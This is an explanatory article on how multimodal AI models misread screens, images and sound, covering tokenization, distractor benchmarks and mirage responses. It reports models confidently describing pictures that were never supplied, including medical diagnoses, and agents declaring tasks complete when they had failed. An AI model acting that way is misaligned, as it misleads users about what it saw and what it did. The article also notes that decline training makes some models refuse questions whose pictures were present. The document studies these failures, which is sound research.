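# How multimodal AI misreads screens, camera images and sound, and how to test for it

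## How does a model take in a screen, an image or a sound, and what counts as misreading it?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as input as well as text. These include vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and audio-language models, which take sound and text and answer in text or speech. Developers build agents with both. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A voice agent holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks through software tools, such as an ordering system. Each agent's next action depends on how the model interprets the screenshots or sound.

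The core of a multimodal model is a language model, which processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. The model must first convert images and sound into the same format. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) describes the standard arrangement for images. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each, an adapter converts those lists into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model processes the picture and words together. Many recent models treat sound in much the same way. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a design that combines images, audio and text in one sequence.

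### From a screenshot to tokens

Large images are usually scaled down before they reach the encoder. *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of tokens it can use. Each token represents a block of 28×28 pixels, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1000×1000 pixel image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while the others accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. By default, the service scales larger images down to fit these limits.

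Other developers do roughly the same with different numbers. OpenAI uses blocks of 32×32 pixels for its recent models, and MiMo-V2.6 merges 16×16-pixel patches in groups of four to get blocks of the same size. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide to the Gemini models, lists budgets of about 1,120 tokens for a still image by default, 2,240 at the setting Google recommends for computer use, and 70 for a frame of video, which is a sixteenth of the default for a still image.

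To see what shrinking costs, take a 4K screenshot (3840×2160 pixels) with a small square button on it, 32 pixels wide and 32 high.

| Model and setting | Screenshot after shrinking | Button after shrinking | Share of the button's pixels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1456×819 | about 12×12 | 14% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | about 21×21 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 2105×1184 | about 18×18 | 30% |
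| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 3840×2160 | 32×32 | 100% |

Anthropic publishes the shrunken sizes for Claude, and the other figures are calculated from the limits that the two companies state. In the worst row, one token covers a piece of the original screen about 74 pixels square, so the button shares its token with whatever surrounds it. A digit 11 pixels tall shrinks to about 4 pixels, which makes it hard to tell a 3 from an 8.

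This case is worse than a typical one. Many 4K displays draw everything at double size, so the button starts out bigger. The setting can matter more than the model, as the two Astra rows show. An agent can also ask for a full-resolution crop of one region, but it needs a reason to suspect that the region matters. Sometimes the developer's software has to shrink the screenshot instead of the service, and the detail is lost there. Anthropic, for example, rejects oversized screenshots returned through its computer-use tools.

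Shrinking a screenshot also changes the coordinates of what it shows. Claude gives coordinates in the shrunken image, and the surrounding software must convert them back. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a 1920×1080 screenshot becomes 1456×819 on the older models, because the token limit is stricter than the limit on side length at that size. A programmer who considered only side length would expect 1568×882. If the software converts from that size, a click that the model places at (1000, 600) lands about 94 pixels too far left and 57 too high on the real screen. Other clicks shift too, and no error message appears.

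### From a sound wave to tokens

A microphone produces a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a common way to turn this waveform into tokens. The software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second. Then, every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. The result is a mel-spectrogram, in effect a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other ("mel" refers to a spacing of the bands that roughly follows human hearing). An encoder then compresses this picture eightfold along the time axis, so that one token covers about 80 milliseconds of sound.

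The rate at which models take in sound varies a good deal. *OmniVinci* (2025) turns 30 seconds of audio into 3,000 spectrogram columns and then into 750 lists of numbers, one for every 40 milliseconds. MiMo-V2.6 reduces audio to 6.25 inputs a second, or one for every 160 milliseconds. Google gives two rates for Gemini, 25 tokens a second in *Media resolution* and 32 in *Audio understanding*.

A low rate of inputs can still preserve a lot of detail, because each input is a list of thousands of numbers. The loss is easier to identify in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which skips the spectrogram. Its codec divides the waveform into 40 pieces a second and replaces each piece with one of 4,096 codes. Each code takes 12 bits, so a second of sound becomes 480 bits, and any difference between two sounds that share a code is permanently lost. Some detail is lost even earlier, as when Google merges multi-channel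 recordings into a single channel before Gemini processes them. This removes the differences between microphones that would help locate a voice.

A voice agent can also work without audio tokens. In a transcribe-first system, a speech recogniser converts speech to text, and the language model receives only that text. Developers can read the transcript and use any text model. But the transcript leaves out tone of voice, background noise and the speaker's identity unless the recogniser adds notes about them. It also leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty, so if "fifteen" and "fifty" were almost equally likely, the language model still receives only "fifty".

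An audio-language model receives the sound more directly, so it can in principle preserve an ambiguity until it generates a response. Whether it does so in practice is less clear. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder on 20 million hours of audio, 90% of it speech-recognition data, so the encoder has presumably learned mainly to keep the information needed for a transcript.

### The loop, and what a screenshot leaves open

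An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, decides on an action, carries it out and receives a new observation. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,019 agent runs on computers and phones, records this sequence as a task instruction followed by steps, each containing a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. The longest runs have 100 steps.

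The state s is everything in the surroundings that bears on the task, such as the files on the disk, the windows behind the front one, and whether a remote server has accepted a payment. The observation o is what the model receives. Several states can give the same o, a condition that researchers call partial observability. For instance, after a click on "Save", a window may look the same whether or not the program has written the file. If the two states call for different actions, reading the screen more accurately doesn't help, and the agent has to get another observation, for example by opening the folder.

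Memory of earlier steps also helps. In *ENVS*, a method for training computer-use agents, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the agent's choice as π(aₜ | x, o≤ₜ, a<ₜ), the probability of an action aₜ given the instruction x, all observations so far and the agent's earlier actions. An agent that opened the folder two steps ago can use that history as well as the current screenshot.

Encoding adds a second source of the same problem. The language model receives only the tokens e(o), not o itself, and two screens that differ in one small digit can produce nearly the same tokens. In this case, though, the screen did contain the answer, and a person looking at it would have known it. So when an agent gets something wrong, it matters whether the answer was missing from o or only from e(o).

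### Where an error can enter

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person who asks an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. If the assistant places the order on a courier's website, seven things can go wrong.

| Place of the error | What happens to the package |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A lorry drives past, and the microphone picks up "fif", a roar and "Oak Street". |
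| Encoding | The recording is clear, but compression blurs the end of the number. |
| Interpretation | The tokens still support "fifteen", and the model takes the number to be fifty. |
| Choice of evidence | The model gets "fifteen" right, then follows a bystander who called out "fifty". |
| Reasoning | The model has the right address and the right prices, and picks the dearest service for a customer who wanted the cheapest. |
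| Timing | The customer says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and the order goes out before the correction. |
| Action | The model means to press "Confirm" and gives the position of the button beside it. |

Here, misreading means forming a false or unsupported belief about the surroundings from an image, a screen or a sound. A "belief" is anything the model assumes in what it says or does. The interpretation row is the clearest example. The bystander row also counts, because the model has a false belief about who gave the order. A problem at the sensor or in the encoding leads to misreading only if the model fills in the missing information itself. For example, an assistant has not misread anything if it asks for the number again after the lorry has passed.

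The clause about unsupported beliefs covers lucky guesses. Ivry and colleagues count an assistant as breaking the rules if it guesses the missing number, even when the guess is correct. Sun and colleagues likewise fail a run if the agent gives the right answer without having obtained or checked it through the computer.

A hallucination is a type of misreading in which the model states something about an input that nothing in the input supports, such as a transcript that includes words nobody spoke. Mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" is not a hallucination, because the words sound similar enough that the audio gives "fifty" some support. A distractor is a detail that is present but irrelevant to the task, like an advertisement beside the courier's form. Occlusion means that one object hides all or part of another, as when a pop-up covers a button.

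That leaves the action row, which is a locating error: the model knows which element to use and gives the wrong position for it. Many papers call this a grounding error. Neo and colleagues isolated it with a very simple task. They gave UI-TARS 1.5, an open computer-use model with 7 billion parameters, 1,445 images that each showed one coloured square on a plain background, with the instruction to click on it. The square filled exactly one patch. The model hit the right patch 413 times and the patch directly below it 837 times. (The abstract gives a failure rate of about 50%; these counts imply 71%.)

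Yet when the researchers trained a simple linear readout on the model's middle layers, it recovered the true position with an average error under 10 pixels, close enough to hit the square. The model had encoded and interpreted the position correctly, and the error arose when it produced its output. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that clickable items tend to be below eye-catching ones, but they did not test this. A larger or newer model might not make the same error.

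How researchers classify errors affects how much misreading they report. Sun and colleagues classify wrong coordinates as action errors, and limit perception errors to invented interface elements, misread text and missed cues such as a loading sign. Researchers who counted wrong coordinates as perception errors would report more misreading from the same runs.

The order alone also does not show which row of the table the error belongs to, because a package sent to number fifty looks the same whether the microphone, the encoder or the language model was at fault. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change the input deliberately and observe the response. There are three kinds of change, each with its own correct response. An answer-preserving change leaves the correct answer as it was. If faint traffic noise is added behind a "fifteen" that remains audible, the assistant should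 place the same order as before. Evidence removal takes away information needed for the answer. If silence replaces the number, and nothing else in the recording or the customer's records reveals it, the assistant should ask, look again or decline. An answer-altering change makes a different answer correct. If the customer says "sixteen" instead, the order should change to match.

### Why a false reading costs an agent more

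When a system that only answers questions about a picture makes an error, the user can often check the answer against the picture, and the next question starts from the same picture. An agent's actions, however, change what it observes next. Once the assistant has typed the misread "50" into the courier's form, the next screenshot contains a 50, and the courier's system returns prices and delivery times for that address. Such errors can accumulate over a long task.

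There is also no signal that the reading was false. The courier's website accepts 50 Oak Street in place of 15 because both are valid addresses. Even in OSWorld, a widely used set of tasks on live desktops, the agent usually gets only a single verdict of success or failure at the end. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failed run often does not show which earlier action caused the failure. Outside a test, there may be no verdict at all. Having a second model check the record is not a dependable substitute. When Sun and colleagues had 27 models judge finished runs, the typical mistake was to accept a failed run in which the agent had declared the task complete.

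Unlike a one-off answer, the loop lets an agent look again, for example by rereading the form before it presses "Confirm". But rereading only helps if the agent compares the screen with something other than its own mistaken belief. In the Oak Street case, the form shows fifty, which matches the model's mistaken number, so the check passes. Reading the address back to the customer is a better check, because the customer knows the right number.

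## Why do irrelevant details change a model's answer about a picture?

One puzzle asks which of several groups of cats matches a description of five kittens with particular coats and ears. The correct answer is group D. Suppose someone draws a red oval around group C and labels it "Five Cats". The label is true, but the cats in C don't fit the rest of the description. A model that switches its answer from D to C has made a mistake, even though every cat is as easy to see as before.

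Blurring the picture in the courier example could produce the same wrong answer for a different reason, because the model could no longer make out the coats. The blur would cause an error at the sensor or in the encoding, while the label would affect which evidence the model uses. Neither change alters the correct answer, but they need different remedies, since a sharper image would help only with the blur.

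### Damaged pictures and irrelevant ones

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on images with 49 kinds of distortion, from fog to JPEG compression. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points across nine of the models. Mild glass blur, which resembles a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Some resampling and warping operations reduced accuracy by up to 34 points.

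To a person, the darkened picture looks much worse than the mildly blurred one. A plausible reason the blur hurts the model more is that its encoder works on small patches, so scrambling the fine detail inside a patch does more harm than dimming all of it. Whatever the reason, a tester can't judge by eye how much evidence a distortion removes for a model.

Irrelevant content can itself make a model less accurate. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 13 models in which the experimenters swapped the right picture for a random one from another question. The models were less accurate with the random picture than with no picture, so the random picture must have affected their answers. By contrast, shuffling the order of the right picture's tokens lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.8 points.

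### Adding a true but useless label

The cat puzzle comes from the instructions for building Distract-Bench, a set of 506 edited pictures that Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They started with 800 questions from two visual maths collections, MathVision and MathVista, and from MMMU, which covers academic subjects. People designed 100 example distractors. For each remaining question, GPT-5.5 looked up three similar examples and wrote an editing instruction, which the image generator GPT-Image2 carried out.

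Human experts then checked every picture. A distractor had to have an obvious meaning, be true and plausible, and leave the correct answer unchanged. It could also point toward a particular wrong answer. The 506 pictures are the ones that passed this check.

The researchers tested ten models. Five are reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, meaning that other teams trained it further to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B also comes in an ordinary and a reasoning version.

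| Model | Correct before edit | Correct after edit | Drop in points | Right answers that mention the distractor | Wrong answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 | 12.0% | 32.6% |
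| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 9.1% | 53.4% |

Every model did worse after the edits, and every model mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the distractor entered the reasoning and caused the errors. That must be true of some answers, but the counts don't support it for all of them. Nearly 60 of GPT-5's wrong answers mention the distractor, but the edits lowered its score by only 18 questions, so it would probably have got many of those questions wrong without the edits. The 18 is a net figure, though, so if the edits also turned some wrong answers right, more than 18 went from right to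 wrong. About two thirds of the Qwen2.5-VL base model's wrong answers never mention the distractor, although it may still have influenced some of them.

The researchers also damaged the same 506 original pictures with noise, blur and similar effects, to check whether distraction was just another kind of damage. They compared the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. On average, the reasoning versions kept 1.3 points more than their base models under damage but 5.0 points less under distraction, so the two changes seem to test different weaknesses. The difference is smaller when comparing individual questions. A base model and its reasoning version agreed on whether a correct answer stayed correct in 84.5% of cases under damage and 82.3% under distraction.

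### Distractors in the picture and in the question

Earlier work on text-only reasoning models found that irrelevant sentences make them write more and answer less accurately. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant details in pictures have the same effect. Its data set, Idis, has two parts. The first starts from 4,050 photographs of a single main object, to which an image generator added one to four other objects. The second starts from 3,152 maths problems with diagrams. For these, a program placed extra figures on a blank strip beside the diagram, or the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the question.

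In tests of four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, extra objects and figures lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL's average response shrank from 397 tokens with one distractor to 361 with four. On the maths problems, its reasoning grew from 2,558 words with one irrelevant sentence to 3,181 with four.

At least 94% of Qwen3-VL's responses mentioned the irrelevant sentences. When there were four of them, more than a third of the response text was about distractors, which helps explain why the reasoning was longer. Only about a quarter of its responses mentioned the irrelevant figures, however many there were. Bae and colleagues hypothesize that a model keeps returning to text in the question and restating it, but reads a picture more or less once. In practice, a developer can't rely on unusually long reasoning as a warning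 that something in a picture has distracted the model.

The plain photographs are 224 pixels square and the edited ones 1,024, which makes them harder to compare. The same researchers found that larger images shorten Qwen3-VL's reasoning, so the size difference could hide any lengthening caused by the first distractor. The comparison between one distractor and four doesn't have this problem, because those images are all the same size.

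The edits may also have changed the correct answer for some photographs. Models were asked for the category of the "main object". In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly classified a ray as a fish, then answered "Vehicle" after the editor added a tyre. In its reasoning, it chose the tyre as the main object because it was more prominent. An added object that is bigger than the original could reasonably be considered the main one. The maths half doesn't have this ambiguity, and accuracy fell there too.

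On the photographs, the features a model listed in its reasoning were closely tied to its answer. Qwen3-VL was almost never right when more than half of those features belonged to distractors, but was right more than 97% of the time when fewer than a fifth did. Since a model might pick its answer first and then list features to match, the researchers tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They did this by interfering with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a later one. Accuracy rose when they stopped the final answer from drawing directly on the distractor words in the reasoning and fell when they cut off the words about the real target, so the written reasoning does partly determine the answer.

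Telling the models to identify the main object first and use only its features raised accuracy by just 0.5 to 1.2 points. The researchers tried a similar instruction on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background sometimes suggests the wrong kind of bird. They report gains of 1.8 to 4.0 points, but their detailed results show that these apply only to photographs with misleading backgrounds. Across all the photographs, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

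### How an irrelevant picture reaches the answer

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how extra pictures distract a model from the one it needs. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from one picture, and showed that picture with up to five others in shuffled order. They screened most of the added pictures to exclude any that could answer the question alone. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points with one extra picture and 13.3 points with five.

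Five extra pictures also make the input much longer. To measure the effect of length separately, the researchers replaced the extra pictures with plain black images of the same size. Accuracy then fell by only 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the original loss came from what the pictures showed.

With five distractors, LLaVA-OneVision often looked at the wrong picture, picking the right one only 26 to 34% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL picked the right picture at least 81% of the time on every set of questions, but its score still fell by 13.1 points. Telling it which picture to use recovered only 2.3 of those points. Removing the other pictures after it had chosen correctly recovered the whole loss.

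That 2.3 is probably too low, because the prompt that named the picture also changed the instructions about how to answer. Under a stricter score, which requires the right choice in every rotation of the options, that prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 51.4% to 45.6%. Knowing the right picture is unlikely to lower accuracy, so the new instructions may well have done some harm.

The attention-blocking experiment doesn't depend on that prompt. Qwen2.5-VL processes its input in 28 successive layers, and the researchers blocked chosen connections in layers 9 to 17. They tested this on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with one picture but incorrectly with six, and on 4,118 that it answered correctly both times.

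| Connection blocked | Lost answers restored | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor pictures to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractor pictures to the text after them | 47% | 5% |
| From distractor pictures to the last position, which produces the answer | 3% | 2% |
| From everything earlier to each picture | 10% | 57% |

The last position takes little directly from the pictures, since more than 90% of its attention goes to text. But the words of the question come after all the pictures and can absorb information from each. The results are consistent with irrelevant pictures altering the model's internal representation of the question, which the answer then draws on. Blocking this route doesn't fix the problem completely, and the researchers mapped it in only one model. The route may also work differently when the distractor is a label inside the picture that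 the model needs.

Blocking isn't a usable remedy anyway, since it requires knowing in advance which pictures are irrelevant. Huynh and colleagues therefore retrained Qwen2.5-VL on questions with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractor pictures, using the loss

L = L_answer + (λ/4) × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_N), summed over N = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Training reduces L. The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second term, p₀ is the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without distractors, and p_N is the probabilities it gives with N distractors. KL measures how far p_N departs from p₀, and λ sets the weight of this term. The model learns to give the same answer whether or not the distractor pictures are there.

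With five distractors, the strict score rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, a gain of about 16 points. Most of the gain came from the practice questions, since training on them without the consistency term raised the score to 64.1%. The term added about 3 more points. The gain varied by question type, with accuracy rising from 36.4% to 79.5% on questions about the sizes of simple shapes but only from 62.7% to 64.6% on one set of counting questions. Accuracy without distractors also rose by 4 points, so some of the improvement was unrelated to distraction.

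### Does training a model to reason make distraction worse?

In Distract-Bench, all six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models. With 506 questions, some of these differences could be luck. We can roughly check each pair using the published agreement figures. Qwen3-VL's reasoning and base versions both got the same unedited question right in roughly 400 cases. After the edit, the reasoning version alone got about 26 of these questions wrong, and the base version alone got about 13 wrong. If the two were equally distractible, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

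The same calculation gives a clear difference for R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, a borderline one for OpenVLThinker, and differences that could be due to chance for MM-Eureka and MMR1. All six differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. But five of the pairs share one base model, so if that model scored high by chance, all five differences would shift in the same direction.

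R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 are also the only two versions that did worse than their base model on the unedited pictures. Their extra training may have made them worse in general, including by making them easier to distract. *MoGround* (2026) shows a similar pattern across unrelated models. It measures the share of a model's correct answers that are lost when irrelevant context is added. InternVL3-8B got 88% right without the extra context and lost 3.4% of those correct answers with it, while LLaVA-1.5-7B got 46% right and lost 13.6%.

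Newer models are also less affected by irrelevant details, whether or not they reason. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 4.0 points, while the older Qwen2.5-VL, without reasoning training, lost 6.3. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, lost about half as much as GPT-4o, which doesn't. The best evidence that reasoning makes distraction worse comes from Bae and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Flash on Idis at different reasoning settings. Accuracy was lower on the high setting than on the low one, even between responses of similar length. This test avoids comparing differently trained models, but it covers only one model, and longer reasoning can lower accuracy for reasons other than distraction.

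So some reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL seem more distractible than the original, but the general claim remains unproven. None of these experiments tested a model released since the middle of 2026, so they don't show how much of the problem remains in the latest models.

Distract-Bench's editing method may also affect its results, because an image generator can alter small details outside the intended edit and a human checker may miss them. A useful control would put the same pictures through the generator with a harmless change, such as a meaningless red squiggle, but Sun and colleagues don't report one. Faint artefacts would presumably affect a base model and its reasoning version alike, so they cast more doubt on the size of the drops than on the difference between versions.

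The added details were also unlike typical clutter, because the instructions to GPT-5.5 asked for bright red annotations near the relevant part of the figure, with values that looked like plausible answers. The selected questions also seem unusually easy. Qwen2.5-VL got 80.0% of them right before the edits, but no more than 71% on any of the three collections they came from. If the selection favoured questions that the models had got right by luck, their scores would have fallen somewhat after any edit.

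Irrelevant details can also distract models in unedited pictures. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) tested models on crowded scenes, both real photographs and generated ones, in which each target has an average of 48 other objects of the same kind around it. A typical question identifies one plant among dozens by its striped pot and then asks about that plant. On the real photographs, the best model got only about 53% of such questions right.

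Marking the target directly raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 points. Some of that gain came because the models no longer had to work from a long description, so it doesn't measure distraction alone. Greying out or painting over the similar objects tests distraction more directly, and it improved accuracy further. Giving the models a crop of the relevant region also helped, but asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help.

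## Does the model use what it sees, or what it expects?

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture, because the wording of the question often hints at the answer. The simplest way to find out how much a model depends on the picture is to ask the question without it.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and satellite views. The models should have said that the picture was missing, but on average they confidently described it more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and said there were 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described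 kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers call a confident description of an absent image a mirage, and "mirage response" has the same meaning here. (MIRAGE-Bench is an unrelated benchmark with a similar name.)

### Is it fair to ask about a picture that isn't there?

A model that answers "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" when no X-ray is attached may only be playing along, since the question assumes there is one. This objection is strongest when the prompt contains a falsehood. In one experiment, researchers falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

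But a failed upload puts a model in the same position. A user asks about a mole and the app records an attachment, but no picture reaches the model. If the model then diagnoses melanoma, the user can't tell from the answer that the picture never arrived. A model can also respond to Phantom-0's questions by saying that it can't see a picture, so the test seems a fair check on this kind of failure.

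Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' chat apps detected a missing picture more often than the same models did when accessed through an API, the interface that programmers use. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. Ordinary software can catch the problem more reliably. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that substitutes an all-black image whenever a program omits the picture or fails to load it. A simple check on the variation between pixels then detects the black image and triggers a refusal, though it can't catch a real picture of the wrong thing.

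Models also differ a great deal. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models 1,000 questions each with a black image in place of the right one. The two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Larger models of the same generation did no better. They counted cases in which a model invented an answer even though its internal scores showed that it had registered the black image. These made up 25.5% of the total for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 40.1% for the 72-billion version. The newer Qwen3-VL almost never did this, so the behaviour probably depends more on how developers train a model than on its size.

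Showing a model a blank picture is a different test from showing it no picture, though. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests models that choose an action from a picture of a road. When a grey rectangle replaced the road, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as before in 90% of frames. When there was no image at all, its action changed in 90% of frames. MiniCPM-V 4.5 never chose the same action for a blank image as for the real one, but it chose the same action 99% of the time when the picture came from a different scene. A blank image alone therefore can't show whether a model uses what is in the picture, although some of that 99% agreement may be correct if most of the scenes call for the same action.

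### How much of a test score survives without the pictures?

Asadi and colleagues also ran four commercial models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy.

This measure gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 45% of four-option questions right without the pictures and 60% with them. Its mirage score is 45/60 = 75%. But random guessing would get 25% right, and subtracting that from both figures gives

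(45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 57%.

The distortion is worst for weak models. A model that scores 25% without pictures and 30% with them has a mirage score of 83%, although it has learned nothing from the questions. The correction also makes a large difference to real results. The researchers published how many questions each of three models answered correctly without pictures on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects with four options per question. The last three columns here come from those counts.

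| Model | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Mirage score | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was higher than the gain from adding them. In their own counts, though, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, it got 32.1% right without pictures and gained another 36.7 points with them. On a set of medical questions, the gain was also larger, but by a narrower margin. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the newest of these models also gained the most from pictures.

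Even after correction, a high score shows only that the questions contain many clues to their answers, not that a model ignores the pictures when it has them, as the researchers themselves point out. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same test, it beat every commercial model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can't see X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in how the test's writers phrase questions and wrong answers. The radiologists presumably hadn't practiced on the test's questions.

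Test designers often look for these giveaways by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects than when the prompt didn't mention that the picture was missing, and better in only five. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when the prompt implies there is a picture, but not when it is told to guess. The instruction may also have made the model more cautious, and they tested only one model. In either case, a test designer who relies on telling the model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the picture.

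### Filtering out questions that models can answer blind

The researchers propose a remedy called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first takes the benchmark without pictures. The tester then deletes each question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored. With three models, this deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of the medical set.

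Those figures overstate how many questions are flawed, because lucky guesses alone would cause many questions to be deleted. If three models guess at random and independently on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. For the other two benchmarks, which have five options per question, it is 49%.

The filter also leaves many questions whose wording points toward a wrong answer, because it keeps only those that every model got wrong without the picture. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% right with the pictures, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on a filtered benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a model sees, and Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, would help separate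 questions that give away their answers from lucky guesses.

### Why training lets a model ignore the picture

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In training, a model sees a question Q and a picture V and pays a penalty that grows as it gives the correct answer A a lower probability. A model that makes the best use of the picture has the lowest possible average penalty. The best model that ignores the picture has a penalty higher by

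I(A; V | Q),

the amount of information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?" and 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that never looks at the picture and gives yellow a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question, while a model that always reads the colour correctly has a loss of zero. If half the bananas were green, the lowest possible average loss without looking would be a full bit. So training rewards looking least where the model's expectations are most often right.

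Training data also rarely include missing or mismatched pictures, so training doesn't penalize a model for inventing an answer in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues therefore paired each training question with its own picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, the share of mirage responses to unsuitable pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

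Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong pictures of the same kind, such as someone else's chest X-ray. This is the hard case for an agent too, since an old screenshot of the right program is also a wrong picture of the same kind. The training also made the model wrongly decline some questions that had the right picture, from 3.5% to 25% of them across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

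### Can mirages happen when the picture is there?

A model that can invent a picture might do so even when a real one is present, and its answer would look normal. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They had another model reword benchmark questions in four ways, then compared each model's answers with and without the picture. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model reached the same conclusion in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if it declined to answer without the picture. The main data set pairs each mirage-like answer with a non-mirage-like answer to a different wording of the same question about the same picture.

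The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. With the picture present, a probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 65% and 52%, so the activations seem to carry slightly more information than the wording does.

A second kind of probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture, did far better, at 92% and 77%. But the label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the picture, so this probe may largely be detecting that refusal.

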